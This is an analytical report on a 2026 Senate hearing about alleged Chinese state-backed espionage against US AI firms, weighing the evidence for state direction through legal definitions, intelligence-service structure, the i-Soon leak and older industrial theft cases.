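# Chinese State-Backed Economic Espionage Against US AI Companies: The Claim, the Cases and the Critics

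## The claim that AI startups face a state, and the terms needed to judge it

Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. US officials have long accused China of it, and China has repeatedly denied it. On 22 April 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject, titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation", which also covered artificial intelligence. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer and one of the three witnesses, told the senators that American firms do not compete with Chinese rivals in any normal sense, because a state backs those rivals. "This is a U.S. startup versus the PLA," Lyons (2026) wrote in *Written Testimony*. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, which have their own intelligence and cyber units.

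Lyons was a senior operations officer at the CIA and left government in 2021 to help found the 2430 Group, according to *Tom Lyons*, a short biography from The Cipher Brief. The group is a non-profit that researches state-sponsored espionage against Western businesses and helps US companies and universities defend their innovations. Lyons therefore has first-hand knowledge of the field and a professional interest in companies taking the threat more seriously. He told the committee that nobody can work in US intelligence without seeing the evidence of Chinese economic espionage. Outsiders cannot check such evidence, but his testimony relies on cases that are already public.

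His wording changed slightly when he spoke. The political news service Legis1 quoted him as setting the startup against "the resources of the PLA", and Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'* has much the same phrase. The spoken version is easier to defend because a Chinese competitor might draw on state money or stolen designs without any soldier or intelligence officer taking part in the theft.

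### How the argument runs

Lyons begins by saying that the Chinese government has made acquiring technology a national priority, through formal plans such as the industrial programme Made in China 2025, and has put funding and organisations behind it. Anyone hoping to please Beijing can find out which technologies it wants.

Lyons testified that talent programmes, Chinese government schemes that recruit experts who bring skills from abroad, offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, plus housing, laboratory space and a share in a company. He added that Chinese citizens who refuse a government request for help face prison under the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In the United States, by his count, the Justice Department brings ten to twenty cases a year, and the fines come to a fraction of the value of the stolen technology. A person who weighs the reward and the chance of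 success against the penalty and the chance of getting caught will conclude that stealing is worth the risk. Lyons infers that prosecuting thieves one at a time cannot work, since each conviction leaves the incentive in place for everybody else.

In the third step, a Chinese company brings the copied product to market and state subsidies push the price down. The inventor, who has to recover the cost of research, loses customers and eventually leaves the business. Lyons traces this pattern through several older industries, including wind turbines and telecoms equipment. Subsidy matters because a thief who had to earn a normal profit would be a much less dangerous competitor.

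Finally, Lyons told the committee that American companies treat the problem as a compliance issue, even though they are defending themselves against the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. He attributes this more to the slow pace of the harm than to stupidity. Years can pass between the first approach to a company and the theft, and more years before the company loses a contract to a rival product, so an executive looking at this quarter's earnings sees no emergency. Companies that detect a theft often keep quiet because they fear retaliation in the Chinese market or a fall in their share price. Accounting rules also contribute to the silence. US companies must disclose a loss of this type only if it is probable and they can estimate it, and hardly anyone can estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor.

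That last point weakens Lyons's claim as well as supporting it. If most thefts never come to light, nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many there are, and no public count supports his statement that thousands of incidents occur.

The second step is also in some tension with the slogan. An account built on incentives explains how many people might steal without being ordered to. It holds the state responsible for the conditions that encourage theft, but leaves open whether the PLA or the MSS took part in any particular case. Lyons describes a party-state that "compels theft" in one place and a system that has made stealing the sensible choice in another. He also insists that Chinese nationals are often the system's first victims, some coerced and others unaware of who is sponsoring them.

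### What the other witnesses disputed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for *Stealth Stealing* (2026) lists two further witnesses, neither of whom endorsed this picture without qualification. Mark Cohen, a lawyer who served as the US patent office's first intellectual property attaché in Beijing, accepted that theft happens but objected to how Washington describes it. In *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, Cohen (2026) argued that the phrase "IP theft" has come to cover lawful competition, uneven regulation and forced technology transfer as well as actual theft. He had resigned as an adviser to a commission on the subject, partly because he thought its loss figures were overstated. He also pointed out that much Chinese innovation comes from people and companies outside the state.

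Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, warned against making policy on the assumption that China's advances in AI rest solely on theft, since Chinese AI researchers are "genuinely innovative". Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, was more careful than Lyons about the state's role. Several Chinese companies have used American models for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner told the committee that the FBI and the intelligence agencies should answer whether those companies coordinate their efforts and whether the government helps them.

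The senators also had doubts. Thom Tillis, who chaired the session in place of Chuck Grassley, opened by urging Americans to stop believing that China cannot innovate, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). Josh Hawley asked what good it would do to beat China if American AI companies then put millions of Americans out of work. Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, warned against a response that simply targets people of Chinese descent.

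### Five claims inside one sentence

"A U.S. startup versus the PLA" bundles together several statements that could be true or false independently of one another:

1. Chinese intelligence services want American AI technology. Published plans show what the government wants. What the services want has to come from their own conduct, such as an officer's attempt to recruit an engineer.
2. The services direct the thefts. Proof would be instructions, payments or a working relationship between an official and the thief, dating from before the theft.
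3. The PLA and the MSS are the actors. This is a matter of attribution, meaning the judgement that a particular person, group or government was behind an act, with a stated degree of confidence. The rival candidates are private companies, local governments and people who steal in order to start a business.
4. Startups are singled out. Evidence would have to show that thieves pursue young companies more than large ones, or by different means.
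5. Companies cannot defend themselves alone. This depends on the cost and quality of defence. It could hold even if most thieves worked for themselves.

Lyons's testimony gives the fourth claim little support. His four main case studies are American Superconductor, Nortel, Google and Apple, none of which was a startup when it lost its secrets. He describes ways a small company might be exposed, such as accepting investment without knowing that it comes from a state, but he names no AI startup as an example.

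### What an AI company has that is worth taking

Toner sorts AI developers' secrets into four kinds: the finished model, and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. Her main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

A finished model is a file of numbers called model weights. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, so copying it out of a company unnoticed is hard, though possible. Anyone who gets the file can run and modify the model without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training required. Toner reports broad agreement that weights are the most important thing for a frontier company to protect. Distillation is less valuable to a rival because it lets the rival speed up or skip parts of its own training but doesn't provide the weights.

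Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for designing and training models. They include the model's architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and ideas that nobody has tried yet. Such a secret may fit in a sentence or two. A thief can take it from an internal chat, and a researcher who changes jobs takes it along without copying anything. This makes algorithmic secrets the hardest of the four to guard and to prove stolen.

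Training data ranges from trillions of words scraped from the internet to small, costly collections of examples and ratings that people wrote by hand. The sensitive part of hardware is the chip design. A stolen design has limited value to anyone without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates the great majority of those. The chips themselves are not secret, but US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

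According to Toner, thieves have already taken three of these kinds of secrets: algorithmic secrets from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, training data from the supplier Mercor in 2026, and chip information from Google. She doesn't name a culprit for the OpenAI or Mercor break-ins, and she lists no thefts of frontier model weights.

Few AI startups can pay for a frontier training run, so few have model weights that a foreign state would badly want. But a company of twenty people can own a valuable training method or chip design, and it is unlikely to employ anyone whose job is to catch spies.

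### The two offences

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that news reports often confuse. Both involve a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. For either crime, the defendant must have knowingly stolen the secret, copied or passed it on without permission, or received it knowing it was stolen.

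The two offenses differ in what else prosecutors must prove. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, 18 U.S.C. 1831, the defendant must have intended or known that the act would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. Trade-secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832, requires no link to a foreign government. Instead, the defendant must have intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must have intended or known that the act would harm the owner. The table draws on the statute and on the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

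| | Economic espionage (1831) | Trade-secret theft (1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or its body or agent | Anyone but the owner, the thief included |
| Type of benefit | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic only |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | Defendant intended it or knew of it |
| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | No proof needed | Required |
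| Maximum for an individual, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation, per count | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Courts can impose higher fines than these, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as completed thefts, and a conviction doesn't require that the foreign government gained anything.

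Whether AI startups face a state depends largely on who counts as a foreign government. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) section extends the term "foreign instrumentality" to any company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker would qualify, but a private Chinese company would qualify only if prosecutors showed that it had such a tie to the government. Reuters reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* that in August 2026 a federal judge threw out the economic espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom Lyons had cited in April. The judge found too little evidence of a tie to a foreign government but left the theft convictions standing.

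Two other legal constraints affect how much charges reveal about espionage. The Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* policy requires prosecutors to get approval from the head of its National Security Division before they bring an economic espionage charge, so the number of such charges reflects decisions in Washington as well as the number of spies. The law also covers only some know-how. The department has argued that memorising a secret can count as taking it, but it prefers cases with tangible evidence of copying. It also concedes that the Act does not apply to people who use skills they developed lawfully, and algorithmic secrets are hard to separate from such skills.

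### Four degrees of state involvement

A verdict under section 1831 depends on the defendant's state of mind, while Lyons raises the question of what the Chinese state did. An engineer who steals in the hope of helping Beijing may be guilty of economic espionage even if no official asked for the theft or noticed it, while one who unknowingly takes orders from an MSS officer posing as a businessman may be guilty only of theft. In practice the two questions are more closely linked than these examples suggest. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has a model jury instruction, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, with a note reserving it for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity".

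A separate scale for the state's role is still useful. The one below is this report's own and has no legal standing, and its examples are invented.

- **Directed**: the state ordered the act. An MSS officer tells an employee of an AI company which weights to copy and pays for the file.
- **Supported**: the state helped with the act or rewarded it. A provincial talent programme pays a researcher a bonus for bringing along a former employer's unpublished training method.
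- **Tolerated**: the state knew and let it happen. Police in a Chinese city learn that a local company is using a stolen chip design, and they leave it alone.
- **No link shown**: public evidence does not connect the state to the act. An engineer copies source code and takes it to a private company in Shenzhen, and no official appears anywhere in the record.

"No link shown" describes only the public evidence, and secret evidence may show a link. A theft counts as "supported" only if the help or money was tied to that particular theft, not just because general incentives existed. Otherwise, by Lyons's account of incentives, every theft by anyone with a Chinese employer would count as supported, and the term would not distinguish between cases.

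The hard cases lie between "supported" and "no link shown". Many of the people in them are what US counterintelligence officials call "non-traditional collectors". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) defines these as people who acquire technology in support of a foreign government's goals without tasking, training or payment from an intelligence service. They may not even know whom their work serves. One of ODNI's examples is an engineer who pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing secrets about missile detection from a US company. Investigators found that he had applied to Chinese talent programmes and offered to help develop military technology. ODNI does not say that any programme accepted him. On ODNI's account alone, the case would rate as "no link shown", even though ODNI describes the theft as meant to benefit the Chinese government.

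## How China's intelligence services and military are organised to collect technology

The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, also gathers intelligence abroad, alongside the MSS and the PLA. It mostly pursues dissidents and other perceived threats to Communist Party rule, but it is also a large buyer of stolen data. Lin (2026), who runs a technology company, advised a US congressional commission on China against fitting all three into one bureaucratic model. *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin's testimony, described an ecosystem of services, contractors and data brokers with overlapping incentives.

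According to *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, the government created the MSS in 1983 by merging several older bodies, some of them from the police ministry. Its headquarters is in Beijing, but provincial departments and city bureaus do most of the foreign collection. *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA*, a New York Times article that also ran in The Boston Globe, calls the bureaus "their own fiefs". They divide their targets by region. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, the Shanghai bureau works against the United States and its main allies, the Zhejiang department against northern Europe, and Qingdao against Japan and the Koreas. An American company that interests the ministry is therefore more likely to meet an officer from Shanghai or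 Nanjing than one from Beijing.

### Unit 61398 and the American manufacturers

In the best-known case against the PLA, US prosecutors announced charges on 19 May 2014 against Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. All five were officers in Unit 61398 of the PLA's Third Department, then the army's cyber-espionage arm. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, these were the first US hacking charges against known state actors. Prosecutors named six victims and brought 31 counts, including economic espionage and trade-secret theft, covering the years 2006 to 2014.

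| Victim | Its dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear power) | Building four power plants in China and negotiating technology transfer with a state-owned company | Design specifications for pipes and their supports and routing; senior managers' emails |
| SolarWorld (solar panels) | Trade litigation over underpriced Chinese imports | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production lines; its lawyers' advice |
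| U.S. Steel | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers, one of them state-owned | Names and descriptions of its computers, including those controlling access to buildings |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | A joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state-owned steelmaker | Login credentials for virtually every employee |
| United Steelworkers (a union) | Public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |
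| Alcoa (aluminium) | A new partnership with a state-owned company | Thousands of emails, some about the partnership |

The group usually gained access by spearphishing, sending emails that looked trustworthy enough for recipients to open them and install malicious software. Huang and Gu allegedly ran the internet domains used in the operation, and Gu tested the emails before the others sent them.

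Of the six victims, only Westinghouse and to some extent SolarWorld lost technical know-how. Most of the other stolen information would have helped the opposing side in a negotiation or lawsuit. The closest alleged link between the army and a company involves Huang. Prosecutors say that between 2006 and at least 2009 Unit 61398 assigned him to do programming for the state-owned steelmaker, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

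If the allegations are true, officers stole commercial information as part of their jobs, and the case rates as "directed" on the four-degree scale. No court has tested the allegations, because none of the five accused has stood trial. Beijing warned that the charges endangered cooperation between the two countries. A year earlier, when the security firm Mandiant attributed years of corporate theft to the same unit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called such accusations unfounded and "unprofessional".

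### The 2015 agreement and the army's smaller role

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records. The pledge covered only hacking for commercial advantage, so both sides could go on hacking for military and political intelligence, and an officer who persuaded an engineer to carry files abroad did not obviously break it.

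Intrusions had fallen steeply by the following summer. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 network break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

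The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. FireEye dated the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and attributed it to military reform, public exposure and American pressure, including the indictment of the five officers. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. FireEye could see only part of the activity, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom ITIF quotes, pointed out that the hackers may have become harder to detect.

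Meanwhile, Xi was reorganising the army. On 31 December 2015 he moved its cyber operations into a new Strategic Support Force. He was already cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes. The Jamestown Foundation judges that the reforms probably turned military hackers, perhaps including Unit 61398, away from civilian targets and towards military ones. In April 2024 Xi abolished the Strategic Support Force and put a separate Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The change brought the army's hackers closer to the top leadership, but outsiders cannot infer from it what the hackers are now trying to steal.

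After 2015, the army's visible share of commercial hacking shrank, and more of the hacking that came to light was traced to the MSS and its contractors. The ministry had already been doing this work for years, so the army did not simply hand it over. ITIF cites two US cases that show this. In 2018 prosecutors charged two MSS-linked hackers over intrusions that went back to 2006, and in 2021 they charged people tied to the ministry's Hainan department over a campaign that began in 2011. The Hainan department had created a front company for the campaign with help from a local university.

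### How an MSS officer recruited an engineer

The fullest public account of the MSS pursuing a company's secrets concerns Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in its Jiangsu department. Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and was assigned to foreign aviation in the department's Sixth Bureau, which handles science and technology intelligence. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the federal appeals court opinion upholding his conviction, sets out the evidence.

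Xu's method looked like ordinary academic exchange. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited aviation specialists to lecture in China, paid for their travel and gave them a fee afterwards. Before each visit, he told experts from Chinese state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics what technology he wanted. The experts met the visitor, then assessed the value of the information and decided what to ask next. The people Xu approached worked for companies such as Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran, and most had some connection to China.

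In March 2017 a man called Chen Feng contacted David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades, on LinkedIn. Chen claimed to run the Nanjing university's international office. He suggested that Zheng visit and give a talk on composites in aircraft engines, and offered to cover the costs. Zheng agreed to come in May, when he was already planning to see his family, but warned Chen that he could not discuss GE's proprietary information. He didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five export-controlled training files onto his own computer without permission.

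In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name Qu Hui and posing as an official of the provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to have come from "Qu" and could still have seen as a generous lecture fee. Xu told Zheng he was welcome to return.

The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on he wrote to Xu under the FBI's direction. He said he would like another exchange but that GE was sending him to Europe in the spring, and Xu offered to meet him there. Xu's requests became specific, and he asked Zheng to bring his GE work computer and copy its files onto a portable drive beforehand. Xu wrote that the files Zheng had already provided contained "pretty good stuff". They were to meet in a coffee shop, where other GE employees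 were less likely to see them.

Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader and $7,000 in envelopes. Investigators searched the two men's phones and found messages about Xu's work as an intelligence officer and a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades. Someone wiped one of the phones remotely soon after the arrest.

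A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all counts in November 2021, according to the Justice Department, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years. To apply the sentencing guidelines, the judge had to estimate a loss that had not occurred. He assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken one per cent of GE's business for a year, which came to about $50 million. Xu's lawyers had argued that any such loss was speculative and the figure should be zero.

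Xu served about six and a half years. *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Biden, 2024) commuted his sentence to time served in November 2024, on condition that he leave the United States and not return. China released three Americans in exchange, the Washington Examiner reported in *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The deal also freed Ji Chaoqun, another of Xu's recruits, who had gone to Chicago to study engineering and had given the MSS the names of at least nine people to approach.

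This is much firmer evidence of state direction than the Unit 61398 indictment, because a jury heard it and an appeals court reviewed it. However, the FBI was already directing the engineer when Xu asked for the work computer, so the record shows what Xu wanted and how he tried to get it, and his convictions over GE's technology are for attempts. Xu needed only a specialist with a public profile and access to unpublished work, and AI companies of every size employ such people, not just very large ones like GE.

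### i-Soon and the market for stolen data

Xu was a career officer, but private companies do much of the hacking. On 16 February 2024, someone posted hundreds of internal files from one of them, i-Soon, online. i-Soon was a Shanghai company with about 70 employees, and its hacking teams were in the western city of Chengdu. The files included contracts, price lists, chat logs and lists of victims. Researchers matched internet addresses in the files to known hacking campaigns, and few people doubt that the files are genuine. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* warns, however, that whoever leaked the files could have removed or altered some of them, and that companies exaggerate in their sales brochures.

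Before the leak, i-Soon's website listed the police ministry as its leading client, along with 11 provincial security bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Jamestown Foundation cites a count of 120 contracts from the company's Chengdu office: 66 with police, 22 with state security departments and bureaus, one with the PLA, and 31 with other customers, including other government agencies, state-owned companies and universities. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who studied the files, found no contracts with a ministry itself, only with buyers at the provincial level or lower.

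i-Soon sold its work at several stages of completion. According to HarfangLab, a customer could buy a way into a particular victim's network, the data from inside it, or a written briefing on what the data contained. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) points to contracts in which military and police clients asked for the contents of specific email accounts. Customers with their own operators could rent the tools instead, and a system for secretly collecting email cost about $125,000 a year.

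The company also broke into networks on speculation, took a few documents as samples and offered them to any bureau that might be interested. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. According to the Justice Department (2025), i-Soon sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, and charged them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These too are allegations, as the defendants remain at large. A Chinese government spokesperson denied any link to the activities in the leak and said that China prosecutes all cyberattacks.

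Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, said in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) that the government's targeting requirements drive a competitive market among contractors. This makes it harder to tell how far the state is involved in a given theft. If a bureau orders the contents of a named inbox, it has directed the break-in. If it buys data that the contractor i-Soon had already stolen, it has supported the theft by rewarding it. If nobody in government buys the data, the authorities at most tolerated a business they knew about.

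US prosecutors charged two other hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, on the same day. The two allegedly broke into American technology companies, law firms and universities for profit, and Zhou allegedly sold some of the data through i-Soon. Only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. An AI startup could lose its source code in the same way, and it might never learn whether a ministry or a competitor had bought the code, or whether it had been sold at all.

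The leak contains much less about stolen technology than about the contractor market. i-Soon's known victims are mainly Asian governments, telecoms operators and universities, along with Tibetan and Uyghur targets. The Jamestown Foundation says contractors like i-Soon excel at stealing trade secrets, but its example is an attack on Comm100, a Canadian supplier of customer-chat software. Hackers attack a supplier like that to reach its thousands of clients, and these attackers may have had no interest in Comm100's own designs.

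American agencies are still finding groups of this type. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, August 2026) warned of a group whose tools other hackers use against defence contractors, universities and communications companies. The summary of the warning links the group to China but does not name a ministry behind it.

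### Which service would a startup face?

The phrase "a startup versus the PLA" fits the evidence from before 2015 better than later evidence, but the companies that the PLA's Unit 61398 allegedly hacked were long-established manufacturers. An officer from a provincial MSS department, or a contractor who hopes to sell to one, is now more likely than the PLA to target a company with valuable AI research.

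The best evidence for this is the series of cases after 2015 that were traced to the MSS. Only one of i-Soon's 120 contracts was with the PLA, but that is weak evidence, since an army with thousands of its own specialists may rarely need to hire contractors. Lin associates PLA collection mainly with military modernisation and logistics, so a startup that builds software for the Pentagon has more reason to worry about the PLA than one that sells a writing assistant.

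i-Soon relied mainly on phishing, and Thompson told the Jamestown Foundation that changing passwords and installing updates could prevent many of its intrusions. A small company can do both, which weakens the claim that startups are helpless without the government, at least against contractors like i-Soon. An officer like Xu, who has years to spend and a credible university as cover, is much harder to keep out.

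### Military-civil fusion and the duty to help

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of moving technology, skilled people and resources in both directions between the civilian economy and the armed forces, so the army might still end up with technology that somebody else stole. Hu Jintao used the term in 2007, according to ITIF, and China made the policy a national strategy in 2014. Lin calls it central to how the state draws on commercial research and data. Lin also cites recent academic work on the growing number of companies outside the traditional arms industry that take part in the PLA's AI projects.

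ITIF goes further and assumes that any technology a Chinese organisation obtains will strengthen China militarily. The policy can't establish that. A government adopts a national strategy for breaking down barriers because the barriers exist, and a growing number of participating companies implies that many others don't take part. Showing that a particular theft helped the military would require tracing the technology from the thief to a military user. Even that would show only that the PLA benefited, not that it was the startup's opponent.

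Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. ITIF takes this to mean that all Chinese organisations must help, and Lyons told the Senate that citizens who refuse go to prison. On this reading, any Chinese engineer, investor or company must collect technology if an MSS officer asks.

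Some evidence supports it. Liren Lai pleaded guilty in a case about recruiting spies in the US Navy for the MSS, and his lawyers wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no", according to Mint. Defence lawyers have an obvious reason to say this, but it may well be true. ITIF describes Communist Party cells inside companies that influence appointments and management decisions. Officials who control a person's career, or can make trouble for relatives at home, have little need for a law to compel cooperation.

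The argument for the narrower reading starts with the text of Article 7, which sets no penalty for declining to help. Article 28 sets a warning or up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, and leaves heavier punishment to the criminal law. Article 8 says that intelligence work must respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. The i-Soon files also give reason to doubt that the state can simply order companies to help. Police bureaus paid i-Soon for hacking, its employees complained in the company chat that police work brought in little money, and its executives conspired with a rival firm to fix bids at their government clients' expense.

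Article 8 and the mild penalties would not reassure someone the MSS had approached, because Chinese courts offer little protection against the security services. Someone who was paid may also have been pressured. The broad reading of the law is therefore probably right that refusing is hard. But the law is not evidence that a request took place, because it applies equally to an engineer no official has ever contacted. It cannot by itself raise a case above "no link shown".

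### How many people, and how good are they?

Descriptions of the Chinese services often say that China has around 600,000 people working on intelligence and security. Mint attributes the estimate to one unnamed European intelligence agency and gives no method. The total includes security work, and the MSS and the police spend much of their effort watching people inside China. Nobody has said what fraction of the 600,000 ever deals with a foreign company.

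The other figure comes from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who told a House committee in January 2024 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked only on China. Mint dates the assessment to 2023. The ratio compares attackers with one American agency's investigators and leaves out the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and companies' own security teams. It is also unclear who counts as a Chinese hacker. If the number includes contractors, many of them resemble i-Soon's staff, some of whom earned less than $1,400 a month. Lin, who quotes Wray, concedes that the exact ratio matters less than China's ability to run many campaigns at once.

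Officials and analysts in The Boston Globe's article say the MSS once relied on gossip from embassy dinner parties and struggled for decades to win the party leaders' favour. Its rivals in PLA intelligence had more money and better technique, above all in hacking. They say the ministry now has a bigger budget and better training. Mint still calls the apparatus "clunky" and blames sloppy methods for scores of arrests. Xu, for example, travelled to Belgium with evidence of his profession on his phone, and police there arrested him at the FBI's request.

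The overlap between agencies also has drawbacks. The Jamestown Foundation could not tell from the targets of different provincial departments who was supposed to collect what. The foundation suggests that the system may be disorganised, or that leaders may want the agencies to compete so that they don't conspire. One note in the i-Soon files lists Britain's foreign ministry as already taken by another contractor.

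The public record probably makes the services look clumsier than they are, because it consists largely of failed operations. Lin argues that some Chinese hackers accept exposure because they want speed and volume, while others stay hidden for years in the networks that matter most to them. Low skill has not stopped Chinese hackers from getting results. HarfangLab called i-Soon's methods "crude" and its products mostly repackaged free software, but found that the company had spent ten years breaking into government ministries and telephone networks around the world.

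## The earlier record: three industrial cases and the estimates of total loss

Lyons bases his warning to AI companies on older industries. In his account, Chinese thieves took technology from makers of wind power equipment, telephone networks and memory chips, and the victims' business then tended to move to China too. Whether these cases support his warning depends on who stole the technology and whether the theft caused the victims to lose their markets.

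### American Superconductor and its largest customer

American Superconductor, now called AMSC, developed software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. More than 70 per cent of its revenue came from Sinovel, a Beijing turbine maker that Lyons describes as state-backed. In March 2011 Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million in products and services from AMSC, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

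Two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and steal the source code. On 7 March he secretly downloaded it from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel then copied software compiled from the stolen code into several turbines in Massachusetts, AMSC's home state. The turbines' American builders later helped investigators. Lyons testified that overnight Sinovel stopped accepting shipments and stopped paying. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

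A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud in January 2018. The court fined the company $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and Sinovel had agreed to pay AMSC another $57.5 million in compensation. Lyons incorrectly describes the full $59 million as a fine. The judge put AMSC's loss at more than $550 million, while AMSC had claimed at least $800 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel must pay US$59m punishment*.

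Sinovel paid back about a tenth of the damage, which supports Lyons on deterrence but contradicts his statement that victims receive nothing from a prosecution.

No intelligence officer or government official appears in the Justice Department's account, and prosecutors did not charge economic espionage. Despite Sinovel's state backing, the case rates as "no link shown".

The theft clearly hurt AMSC, because the code allowed Sinovel, its main customer, to do without AMSC. It is much harder to attribute China's lead in wind power to the theft, because Sinovel was already a large turbine manufacturer when it stole the code. Lyons says the stolen software now helps power China's wind industry, but he doesn't say how many turbines use it. For a startup, the more practical lesson may be the danger of depending on one customer.

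### Nortel and the hackers in its network

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, is the only one of the three victims whose losses Lyons blames on the Chinese military. He told the committee that PLA-linked hackers had access to its systems for nearly a decade and took research plans, engineering designs and business strategy. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Over the same period, its Chinese competitor Huawei grew from a marginal company into a world leader. By Lyons's figures, Huawei now has 31 per cent of the market, compared with 14 per cent for Nokia and 13 per cent for Ericsson.

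Lyons cites no evidence for the link to the PLA. Much of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from Brian Shields, who led Nortel's internal investigation. Shields said in 2012 that the hackers had been using executives' stolen passwords since at least 2000 and appeared to be working from China. Hackers who stay in a network that long probably have a patient sponsor, which could plausibly be a state. But even if these hackers were in China, they could have been an army unit, a contractor or a competitor. No court has examined the evidence, and state involvement remains unproven.

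Nortel also had other problems. Telephone companies cut their spending sharply when the investment boom of the late 1990s ended, and Nortel's chief executive lost his job in 2004 over an accounting scandal. Lyons relies on timing, but the timing would look the same if Huawei had offered lower prices and hired good engineers. Showing that theft made the difference would require matching Huawei's products to Nortel's designs, which Lyons does not attempt. Ericsson and Nokia faced the same competitor and survived. At most, the theft probably contributed to the failure of a company that was already in trouble.

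### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Micron, an American company, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. According to Lyons, employees illicitly transferred its manufacturing process to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker. The transfer allegedly went through UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) lists the resulting charges of economic espionage against a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three individuals.

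UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but Fujian Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in 2024. Lyons presents the transfer to Fujian Jinhua as fact and does not mention the acquittal.

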